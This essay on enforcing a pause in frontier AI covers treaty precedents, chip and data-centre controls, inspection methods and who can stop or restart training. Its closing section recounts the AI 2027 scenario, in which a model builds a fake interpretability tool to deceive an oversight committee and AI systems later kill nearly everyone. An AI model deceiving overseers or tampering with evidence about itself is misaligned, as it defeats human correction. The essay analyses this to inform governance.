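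The members had committed to a single global system, and Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Much of its exclusivity came from American control of rockets, which gave the allies a reason to build their own. In the early 1970s Washington agreed to launch Symphonie, a Franco-German satellite, only if its owners did not use it commercially. France then pushed for a European rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

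Intelsat's permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and included a procedure for approving separate systems. Domestic satellite networks began to compete in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s. In 1984 President Reagan decided that private American competitors to Intelsat would serve the national interest. Fibre-optic cables then took much of the telephone traffic, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

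A ten-year monopoly would be long enough for most proposed holds, and control of advanced chips could serve the purpose that control of rockets served for Intelsat. But Intelsat could survive competition because a rival satellite only took some of its customers, and the Soviet Union's rival network, Intersputnik, which started in 1971, stayed small and did little harm. A single rival AI project could end a hold even if it served no customers. Reagan's decision is also a warning, because Intelsat's largest member helped end the monopoly once it preferred competition.

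### CERN has no monopoly to enforce

Each member state has one vote in the CERN Council, although richer members pay more. Most decisions need a simple majority, but the Council usually tries to reach a consensus. An AI consortium with equal votes would give the United States the same vote as New Zealand. Forethought rejects equal votes partly because the United States would be unlikely to accept them.

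CERN's convention does not prohibit competing laboratories. Germany, a founding member, has run its own accelerators in Hamburg since the 1960s, and for decades CERN competed with Fermilab near Chicago. Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN as a precedent because it controls access to its own machines, but this gives it no control over machines built elsewhere.

CERN has had no rival in high-energy colliders since Fermilab closed its largest machine in 2011, because such machines cost so much to build. The United States started building a bigger collider in Texas, but Congress cancelled it in 1993 after the estimated price more than doubled. Cost might give an AI consortium a similar monopoly if a frontier training run reached $1 trillion, but probably not for long. Physicists can't copy a collider by studying its results, but AI developers can catch up by distilling a stronger model, stealing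 its weights or finding a cheaper method. CERN also has to publish its results, and a consortium that published its training methods would help its rivals.

So the name "CERN for AI" describes a way of sharing costs and research, and a hold would need a ban in addition.

### The Baruch Plan and the veto

In 1946 the United States proposed both international ownership and a ban. A group of government advisers had concluded in March that inspection alone could not stop countries from diverting civilian nuclear plants to making bombs. If an international body owned every dangerous plant, inspectors wouldn't have to guess what a government intended, because any national plant of that kind would be a violation.

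This argument applies only partly to a hold on capability. Large data centres would still be legal, so inspectors would have to look for forbidden training among the permitted work.

Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Under it, an International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all nuclear activity that could threaten world security, starting with uranium, and would license and inspect the rest. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working.

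Baruch added a condition that the advisers had not proposed. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its decisions, and Baruch insisted that no country should be able to use a veto to escape punishment for breaking the agreement. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto and proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls.

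At the end of December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement, and the talks broke down over the next two years. It would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs, which was probably a bigger obstacle than the veto. Soviet scientists were also close to having a working reactor, which they started that December, so Stalin had good reason to wait.

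Brundage sees some hope in the differences from the Baruch Plan. Private companies developed frontier AI, so it did not begin as a military technology, and the supply chain for advanced chips has tighter bottlenecks than the one for nuclear weapons. He would also consolidate only the most capable AI, whereas the Baruch Plan covered all nuclear fission. But private ownership means shareholders would need compensation, and governments now see in AI much of the military importance they saw in atomic energy in 1946.

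Forethought's treaty has two of the problems of 1946. China would have to stop its frontier training while the United States kept the majority of votes in the only remaining project. Forethought also counts enforcement as a major decision, which requires two-thirds, and the other members together have only 48% of the shares. The United States could therefore veto its own punishment, which Baruch thought no country should be able to do. The kill switches are meant to make up for this, but a government that had decided to defect would try to disable them first.

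### How long it would take

Intelsat, one precedent for such a consortium, formed fairly quickly. President Kennedy committed the United States to a global satellite system in May 1961, and the interim agreements followed 39 months later, after two years of negotiation. CERN took about 51 months from the first UNESCO resolution in June 1950 until its convention came into force, and its first accelerator did not start until 1957.

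If an American president committed to a consortium in January 2027, members would sign the treaty in April 2030 at Intelsat's pace, and it would take effect in April 2031 at CERN's pace. Both dates fall after 2028, when company leaders expect AI research to be fully automated, and not long before METR's estimate of 2032.

Governments could copy some of the methods that helped set up Intelsat quickly. The United States negotiated with a small group, the Europeans bargained as a bloc, and everyone postponed the hardest questions by signing an interim agreement. Forethought proposes using all three, and it thinks a sudden change in political sentiment could make an agreement possible. Hiring an existing company would also avoid the years needed to build a laboratory from nothing.

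Other conditions are less favorable to a consortium than they were in the 1960s. Europe could not realistically have built a rival satellite system then. Today's allies have more leverage because American AI depends on their chip industries, so they may hold out for better terms. AI also matters more to the military than satellite telephone calls did, so governments are less willing to share it. China, the most important country outside Forethought's proposed founding group, has its own developers and much more to lose than the Soviet Union had in satellite communications.

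An EU envoy said at the end of November that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026). The new European laboratory will not open until the second quarter of 2027, four to seven months into that period.

Governments could save time by starting with the ban. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and a few other countries could each impose a moratorium at home, then build a treaty and the consortium on those moratoriums. The United States would need a law to do this, but nine governments wouldn't first have to agree on shares, sites and voting rules. If they settled those terms while the moratorium was in force, the hold would come before the consortium.

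## Controlling computing power instead of merging developers

A moratorium on frontier training is easier to enforce if governments can find and count something that training requires. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. Governments that controlled those chips might hold every developer to the same limit without merging any of them. That would disprove the fourth premise of the case for consolidation, which is that no less drastic policy does the same job.

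### From lithography machines to data centres

Chipmakers use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, a process called lithography. The finest patterns, used in advanced processors, need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes EUV machines. TSMC in Taiwan has about 90% of the market for making advanced processors, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run.

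Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips that feed it data. Nvidia designs most AI chips, though Google, Huawei and others design their own. The supply chain ends at the data centres. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising their interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, write that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that owners could declare.

| Step | Main suppliers | Share | Location |
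|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% | Netherlands |
| Most advanced processors | TSMC | About 90% | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all | South Korea, United States |
| AI chip design | Nvidia | The vast majority | United States |
| Data centres | Operators of large sites | About 99% of AI compute | Mostly the United States |

In China's own supply chain, Huawei designs chips and SMIC makes them with older lithography machines. In August 2026, IFP estimated that the United States produced 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China but had access to only about ten times as much. Chinese developers had narrowed the gap by buying some powerful chips with Washington's approval, obtaining others through smugglers, renting American chips through cloud services, and possibly ordering more from foreign factories through front companies.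 The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips in Thailand.

The biggest remaining gap is the older lithography machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. IFP considers them the most significant bottleneck in making AI chips, but no China-wide ban covers them. The proposed MATCH Act would require one. Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls in early December.

Controlling chipmaking machines and factories works slowly, because chips last a few years and a developer that can't buy new ones can still train on those it has. Holding capability for one to three years therefore depends mostly on controlling data centres. Over a decade, the factories matter more, because controlling them determines how many chips exist and who gets the chips.

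### Licences, registers, caps and inspections

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 combines all the main ways of limiting compute. Chip factories could keep working only under monitoring. Member states could normally sell chips to each other but not to outsiders. Any sale of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both the United States and China, since a country could otherwise join, build factories and then leave.

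The draft would require any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and submit a register of their locations, types and quantities, with serial numbers where available. They would have to update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

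The draft would consolidate chips without merging companies. Companies would keep ownership of their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move them into a bigger facility and use them remotely.

It also caps training by the total number of operations:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors on site, approved methods only |
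| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

These thresholds fit together because a cluster just small enough to escape the register could not quickly do a banned run. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, while a cluster of 100,000 could perform 10²⁴ in under three hours.

Inspectors would have continuous access to declared sites. If they couldn't establish what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear sites on this scale, using more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

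The cap is strict. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. But existing models could stay in use.

A hold could use a looser cap. Under the 10²⁷ FLOP limit in Forethought's treaty, 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to complete a banned run. Inspectors would then mostly have to find clusters of about that size or larger, which Scher and colleagues think is fairly easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 chips and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

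### How many chips governments could find

Large data centres are easy to spot. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can detect its buildings, power lines and waste heat. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on what companies publish about their sites. For smaller clusters, governments would rely on sales records, compulsory reports, interviews and whistleblowers.

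In the timetable from Scher and colleagues, governments register clusters of 10,000 or more chips on the first day, clusters of 1,000 by day 10 and clusters of 100 by day 100. Registering clusters of 16 takes until the second year, past the draft's 120-day deadline. But the largest sites hold most of the chips, so monitoring could cover most of the world's compute within weeks.

The AI Futures Project estimated for *AI 2040* that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten explains that this estimate relies on a similar mixture of visible sites and customer records. The project calculated that if China hid the other 1.5% of its chips and used them to train a dangerous military AI, it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

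Many chips are still missing. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. In *AI 2040*, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. If those 500,000 chips worked together at the same efficiency, they could complete a 10²⁷-operation training run in about 23 days. But they would draw 350 megawatts before cooling, which would be hard to hide in one place, and spreading them across many sites would slow training.

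A 1.5% gap is easier to tolerate while other projects keep improving. Kokotajlo argues that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones, which in his scenario have about 200 times as much compute for AI research. But the open projects keep improving for most of that scenario. In a capability hold they stop, so a covert project would only need to pass a fixed limit to take the lead. A hold therefore needs better chip tracking than a slowdown does, or a plan to resume development quickly if someone cheats.

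The AI Futures Project is unsure of its estimates. *Additional research for Plan A*, the follow-up to *AI 2040*, says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and that much more work could improve the analysis.

### What inspectors can check in 2026

Finding a chip doesn't show what it is doing. Inspectors need to tell permitted work from forbidden training without learning a company's secrets or reading its customers' conversations. IFP describes four kinds of technology that could help:

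- meters attached to a data centre, which record signals such as power draw that differ between kinds of work;
- secure hardware inside the chips that can confirm how people use them;
- spot checks, which rerun a small part of the declared work to see whether the results match;
- a trusted AI system that examines confidential records, reports only whether there was a breach, and then has its memory wiped.

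As of August, none of these was mature, and by optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world were working on them. IFP expects that until they are ready, a reliable international agreement would need large-scale inspections or data centre closures.

Limiting the speed of connections between chips is a simpler measure that might help in the meantime. Training a model currently requires much faster connections than running a finished one, so inspectors could require slower cables. This would make large training runs impractical while customers kept using existing systems. It would also stop much of the safety research that involves training, so some sites would need fast connections and closer supervision.

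Estimates of how long better technology would take vary. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special-purpose hardware and build a data centre that both sides trust to run confidential checks. Astral Codex Ten gives one to two years for the technology in *AI 2040*.

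Secure mechanisms inside the chips would take longer. Scher and colleagues accept an estimate of two to five years to develop them, and allow another one to two years to fit them to existing chips. On these estimates, the mechanisms would be ready in three to seven years, too late for a short hold that began today.

Engineers are therefore concentrating on devices outside the chips. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, describes a Berkeley workshop whose participants mostly agreed on a minimum design. The owner of a data centre would declare the work done there, and the other side would check the declaration with devices added to the building and a small verification cluster that can send out very little data. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, proposes a system that builders could in principle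 assemble from off-the-shelf parts. It would keep confidential data inside the facility, but guards and inspectors would have to make sure nobody had changed the wiring.

Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the first hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, adding perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

False alarms could be a bigger problem. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if one side treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation. If there were 500 monitored sites, each with a 2% yearly chance of producing an ambiguous reading, the two governments would have to resolve about ten incidents a year, each of which might be a bug or the start of a breach. They would need to agree beforehand on how much more each side must disclose as suspicion grows.

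### Capability that a training cap misses

Developers can improve models without breaking a cap on training compute, most predictably by finding better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold a year. IFP thinks efficiency may now be rising at least tenfold a year.

Suppose training a model would take 10²⁷ operations when a hold begins. The table shows how many H100s could train an equally capable model in one year as algorithms improve.

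| Time since the hold began | Threefold improvement a year | Tenfold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 year | 11,000 | 3,200 |
| 2 years | 3,500 | 320 |
| 3 years | 1,200 | 32 |

At the slower rate, inspectors could probably still find the relevant clusters after two years but would struggle after three. At the faster rate, the hold might be hard to enforce within two years. Progress could slow once nobody may train larger models, because developers could no longer test ideas at full scale. It could also speed up if people used existing AI systems to search for better algorithms.

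The draft agreement allows for lower thresholds. If delay would be dangerous, the head of its technical body could lower them immediately for 30 days, after which the United States or China could veto the change. A sudden discovery would be harder to handle than steady progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, a sudden gain equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

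So they would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, and research into more efficient AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They think this is feasible because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, and probably only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development.

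Holding capability near the level of automated AI research would make those restrictions much harder to enforce. If AI systems do most of the research, interviews with 5,000 people may not reveal what the systems have discovered. Safety researchers would also need to experiment with training methods, and some of their results could make models more capable.

Capability also comes from compute used after the main training run. Developers can train a finished model further, for example by letting it attempt many problems and rewarding the successful attempts, or let it use more compute on each answer. The draft's 10²³ cap covers the additional training but not the compute per answer, so an existing model could still become more useful without any change to its weights.

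This matters most if the existing model can do AI research. Scher and colleagues write that once such a model exists, governments must control its use as well as the training of new models. They said that models did not obviously have this ability in August 2025, and that watching what a model does would be much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. A hold that starts only once AI models are useful researchers would begin in the situation their agreement tries to prevent.

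A cap on the size of training runs would also miss most experiments, because they are much smaller than a full run. In a year, 100,000 H100s could complete about 3,000 experiments of 10²⁴ operations each. None would come near a 10²⁷ cap, but together they would use about three times as much compute as one run at the cap.

A limit on the share of compute that developers may use for research, such as the one Kokotajlo proposed to a Senate subcommittee, would cover experiments. But it would apply to safety and capability experiments alike, so a strict limit would slow both, and a loose one would leave plenty of room for capabilities to advance.

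### The American rule of November 2026

The United States has begun to control who may rent powerful chips as well as who may buy them. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to overseas data centres that they know will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Officials review applications case by case.

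The threshold is lower than the cluster sizes used for frontier training. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, puts it at 12 million units of total processing performance, a government measure of chip power. That equals about 758 H100s, counted across all linked data centres. In a year, that many chips could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, a fortieth of the 10²⁷ cap.

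Data centres that already supply more than this have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. It also requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the risk of chips being diverted elsewhere is higher. American companies that meet reporting requirements don't need these export licences.

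The rule addresses three of the four ways Chinese developers have obtained compute. It restricts cloud access, tightens controls on countries that smugglers might use, and gives foreign chip designers fewer ways to show factories that their orders fall outside the restrictions. The fourth way, approved sales, remains open. In January, BIS replaced a presumption of refusal for chips such as Nvidia's H200 with case-by-case review, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* (2026) explains.

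Chips are harder to control once they have been exported. In May, BIS confirmed that companies headquartered in China needed licences wherever they operated. But data centres that might have received chips without a valid licence could keep using them until further notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026).

A government could adapt parts of the rule for a hold. The rule already requires exporters and data-centre operators to check their customers, counts the compute of linked sites together, and covers changes in use after the original sale. A hold would need the same checks for every developer and would also need to limit what each could train.

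The present rule has a different purpose, which BIS (2026) describes as stopping customers from using data centres in third countries to get round existing chip restrictions. It limits compute by the customer's nationality and does not restrict what American companies train at home. The rule also removed a 2025 export classification for model weights, which the government had never enforced.

### Which agreements chip control can replace

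Within one country, controlling compute can replace an agreement among companies. An American law could require licences for large training runs, make chip sellers and cloud companies report their customers, and put inspectors in the biggest data centres. Such a law would need neither an antitrust exemption for the developers nor a government takeover of them. In the survival formula, controlling compute lowers each developer's chance of defecting instead of reducing the number of developers.

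Controlling computing power also deals with new laboratories better than a merger does, because their founders would need a licence to train anything above the limit. Merging companies would save inspectors little work, because the chips would still be in the same buildings.

Consolidation has more to offer in controlling algorithms, where compute control is weakest. A single project can track its own researchers' discoveries and keep dangerous algorithms secret, while a regulator has to get that information from several companies. This advantage is small in a six-month hold but grows as better algorithms make smaller clusters dangerous. Consolidation is therefore a more plausible requirement for a hold of several years, though publishing less research and placing auditors inside companies might provide some of the same benefit.

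Controlling compute across countries still requires an agreement. Washington and its allies can restrict the supply of new chips to China, but they can't remove the chips already there or stop SMIC from making more. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with about a tenth of America's compute. They could exceed a fixed limit if the Chinese government allowed it, and American inspectors can't enter Chinese data centres without Beijing's consent.

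A global scheme would also need cooperation from the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which supplies other essential chipmaking equipment. These countries have no frontier developers to restrain, but their companies would lose sales. Taiwan poses a special problem because Beijing claims it as Chinese territory. Scher and colleagues suggest following a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

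Their draft gives the United States and China each a veto over every important decision, so either could block a lower training threshold or an inspection. It also gives each government a reason to join, since members could normally buy AI chips and non-members could not. The United States currently withholds chips from China and does not offer to restore access if China accepts inspectors. Washington could offer to relax the November rule in exchange for inspections, but relaxing it would give up part of the compute advantage on which the American lead depends.

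## Who decides to hold or resume inside a consolidated project

A regulator that controls chips or the director of a single national project could freeze every developer in a country. Either way, people have to decide when the hold begins and ends. Whether separate developers restrain each other depends on what each expects the others to do. After a merger, restraint depends on a few people inside one organisation and on who can overrule whom.

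The survival formula gives one merged project an 86% chance of holding for three years, assuming a 5% yearly chance of defection. The actual chance of defection depends on how the project makes decisions. If a lone director reviews the hold every three months, with an independent 10% chance each time of wrongly judging it safe to resume, the hold has a 28% chance of lasting three years. Five separate developers, each with a 5% yearly chance of defecting, would have a 46% chance of all holding that long.

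### The unilateralist's curse

The more people who can end a hold on their own, the more likely it is that one of them will end it by mistake. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse* that this happens even when everyone wants what is best for the group and acts on honest judgement. The person who acts tends to be whoever most underestimates the harm. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar effect in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because every other bidder valued the item at less.

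Suppose five people run a paused project, resuming would be dangerous, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If any one of them may restart it alone, the project stays paused only when all five judge correctly, so the chance of a wrongful restart is 41%. That chance falls to 0.9% if three of the five must agree, and to 0.001% if all five must.

Stricter rules make the opposite error more likely, where the project never resumes even though it safely could. The last column of the table assumes that resuming has become safe and that each person has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it is dangerous.

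| Who can restart the project | Restarts when dangerous | Stays paused when safe |
|---|---|---|
| One decider | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 8% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

A needless pause does harm, such as delaying medicines and shrinking the project's lead. But the same five people can vote again three months later, whereas nobody may be able to undo a disastrous restart. If their errors were independent, a safe project would restart within four votes 97% of the time, even under the unanimity rule. In practice, someone who is too cautious in January probably still is in April, so the risk of never resuming is larger than that figure implies.

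The published version of the paper, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), recommends a norm against acting alone. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that acting without society's consent has mostly turned out well, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. That is a fair point about inventors and dissidents, but it matters less here because the historical record cannot include a mistake that killed everyone.

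The figures for group votes are too optimistic, mainly because the five voters would read the same reports. Suppose half of each person's 10% error rate came from misleading evidence that fools all five at once. A majority vote would then wrongly restart the project 5.1% of the time and a unanimous vote 5.0% of the time, still about half the error rate of one person deciding alone.

Pressure also makes these figures worse. If fear of a rival raised each person's chance of error to 30%, a majority would be wrong 16% of the time. At 60%, a majority would be wrong 68% of the time, more often than one person deciding alone.

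Decision-makers can also learn from each other. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* deals with people who take into account what others have done or chosen not to do. A director who knows that four equally informed colleagues could have restarted the project, and didn't, has good reason to doubt their own view that it should restart. This helps only if the colleagues reached their views separately, because their agreement adds no evidence if they all deferred to the same chairman.

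### Who can stop and restart a government project

In Hastings-Woodhouse's design for a single American project, any technical employee who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could order an immediate halt to a training run. A senior colleague on rotating duty would carry out the order, and would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might have to justify the halt to the auditors and risk monitors within an hour. If these reviewers found the threat credible, it would go to the board and a senior official within several more hours.

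Anyone on a Toyota production line may pull a cord that stops it. An AI project that gave its staff the same power would have more reason to fear sabotage, since a spy could keep stopping runs in the name of safety. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit this risk by requiring senior approval for pauses of more than an hour, or by letting staff only request a pause. The second option is safer against spies but may be too slow in an emergency.

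Restarting would be much harder. Technical staff would have to present a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the next step is safe), and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it. The board would also vote before and after the main stage of training, before the project used a new model internally, and whenever a model got access to new systems or data.

Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in 2025 that nobody could yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time, and concluded that pauses were likely. American nuclear regulators can require a reactor's designers to show that it would suffer a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years, but there is no accepted way to calculate such a figure for AI. If the board enforced its own standard, the project would hold until the science improved, without anyone deciding that it should.

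The table shows who could do what under this design, with ordinary American practice filling in what it leaves open.

| Person or body | Can stop scaling | Can restart it | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | At once, for a short time | No | Managers, or officials who control security clearances |
| Project director or agency head | Yes | Only with the board's approval | The president, directly or through the agency |
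| Board | Yes, indefinitely | Yes, by supermajority | Probably the president |
| President | At once | No | Congress, by impeachment |
| Congress | By law, or by refusing money | By law | Voters |

The design is weakest in the last column. Scientists can lose their access as well as their jobs. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance. He had chaired the advisory committee that opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, and the original charges against him included that opposition.

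The board is safer, but perhaps not by much. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes appointing its members the way the government appoints those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. That board can only make recommendations, so Congress would need to give the AI board binding powers like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

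A body's binding powers don't protect its members from dismissal. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A month earlier, the Supreme Court had let Trump remove members of two labour boards while their lawsuits continued, although the boards' statutes allowed removal only for cause.

The board's voting rule could limit this power. Suppose three of the five members want to resume and two don't. If resuming requires four-fifths of the members in office, the president can dismiss the two objectors and win by three votes to none. If it requires four votes regardless of vacancies, the president still needs the Senate to confirm at least one replacement.

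The president might also order the project to restart without the board's approval. Under Justice Jackson's reasoning in the steel case, the president's power would be at its weakest, because Congress would have given the decision to the board. But a court might take weeks to rule, and until then the hold would depend on whether the project's staff refused the order.

The government's only real stop so far, the June restrictions on Anthropic's models, had no such structure. The Commerce Department both imposed and lifted them. Fortune (2026) described the administration's handling of frontier models that summer as having few rules and little transparency.

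### Who can stop a company

At Anthropic, the chief executive runs the company and the board can dismiss the chief executive. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes four of the board's seven directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as five trustees whom the company has tried to insulate from any financial interest in it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock-market listing, a single share held by the seven founders carries 50.1% of the votes on other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors.

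The trust can't stop a training run itself. If the chief executive were unwilling to hold, the trust would have to find or install directors who favoured a hold, and those directors would have to order it or hire someone who would.

In late October, Anthropic's trust had filled only three of its four board seats, so the board had three trust-appointed directors and three others. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that the company's charter before the listing let the chief executive break ties. If that rule still applied, Dario Amodei could have settled a split vote on a hold.

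Employees can also get a say over one of the four directors the trust chooses. If the trust appoints that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can reject the decision and put the question to the staff, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders' three directors and that one could give them four of the seven votes.

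The founders' power has limits too. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the special share lapses once their holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. A disagreement among the founders about a hold could therefore leave three board seats to ordinary investors, who have a strong financial reason to oppose a hold.

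Even a determined board may lack clear instructions. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) found that Anthropic's filing leaves unclear who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

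Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closer to the decision that a hold requires. It sets a threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic would cross if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automation doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's own plan for that point centres on stronger security, complete logs of AI development, and published risk reports that an outside expert reviews.

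Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever competitors did. Anthropic dropped that promise in February because, if it paused alone, the least careful developers might set the pace. The employee who led the change wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been free to revise its commitments, though many people thought it had bound itself to pause.

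The policy gives the trust some influence over the evidence. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the trust must both approve a risk report if the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, the danger Anthropic adds to what its competitors already cause. Anthropic says that since April the trust has also been able to request an outside review and must approve the reviewers.

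Consolidation would remove the excuse that competitors are going ahead anyway. Anthropic already intends to follow its stricter recommendations for the whole industry if it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. But the company wrote this policy and could still rewrite it.

OpenAI's chain is shorter. A nonprofit foundation owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all its directors. An internal group advises on whether a model is safe enough to release, and the chief executive or a designated alternative decides. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, but many of the foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board.

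The committee's power to halt releases is not enough for a hold, which also has to cover training and internal use.

OpenAI's board also showed that formal power may not be enough to enforce a decision. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, as it was entitled to do. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and four days later he was back. Most of the directors who had removed him left. The episode shows that a board can lose if the staff have somewhere else to go, as they did when Microsoft offered to hire them. It does not show how staff would react to a safety stop, because an independent review found that the cause was a breakdown of trust and not a dispute about safety.

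A merger of all the leading companies would weaken employees' threat to leave for a rival. Employees could no longer use that threat to reverse a hold, but they also couldn't use it to restrain a reckless chief executive.

### The Oversight Committee and its evidence

In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain gets an outside check only after a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo about Agent-4 to the *New York Times*. The White House then amends its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of executives and officials. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive but backs off when employees protest.

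When the researchers present their case against Agent-4 to the committee, the chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests more safety training and monitoring, which would let work continue at almost full speed. In one ending, the committee votes six to four to carry on, and AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, two members vote differently, so the committee decides six to four to slow down, and humanity survives.

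If continuing had required seven of the ten votes, the committee would have slowed down in both endings, and the decision would not have depended on two people.

The rule would not have helped for long if the committee kept relying on its AI systems for evidence. In the ending where the committee continues, the next model, Agent-5, works out what evidence would make the committee stop and ensures that none appears. It builds a fake tool for reading AI models' thoughts, which passes every test but wrongly reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. All ten members see the same false result, an extreme case of the shared error that makes five votes little better than one. Anthropic's policy warns of the same danger once AI research is nearly automated, when AI systems might do much of the work behind risk assessments and be able to tamper with the evidence.

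In the other ending, the committee gets proof only after it has slowed down, and it would never have got it if it had demanded proof first. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies of Agent-4 about their past research. The copies can't coordinate their stories, and their contradictions expose them.

After the American companies merge, the committee has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president. All of them must approve changes to the AI systems' instructions, and each can read the others' conversations with the systems, which is meant to stop any member from using AI to plot against the rest. These rules cover whom the systems obey, but they don't specify how many members it would take to stop a training run.

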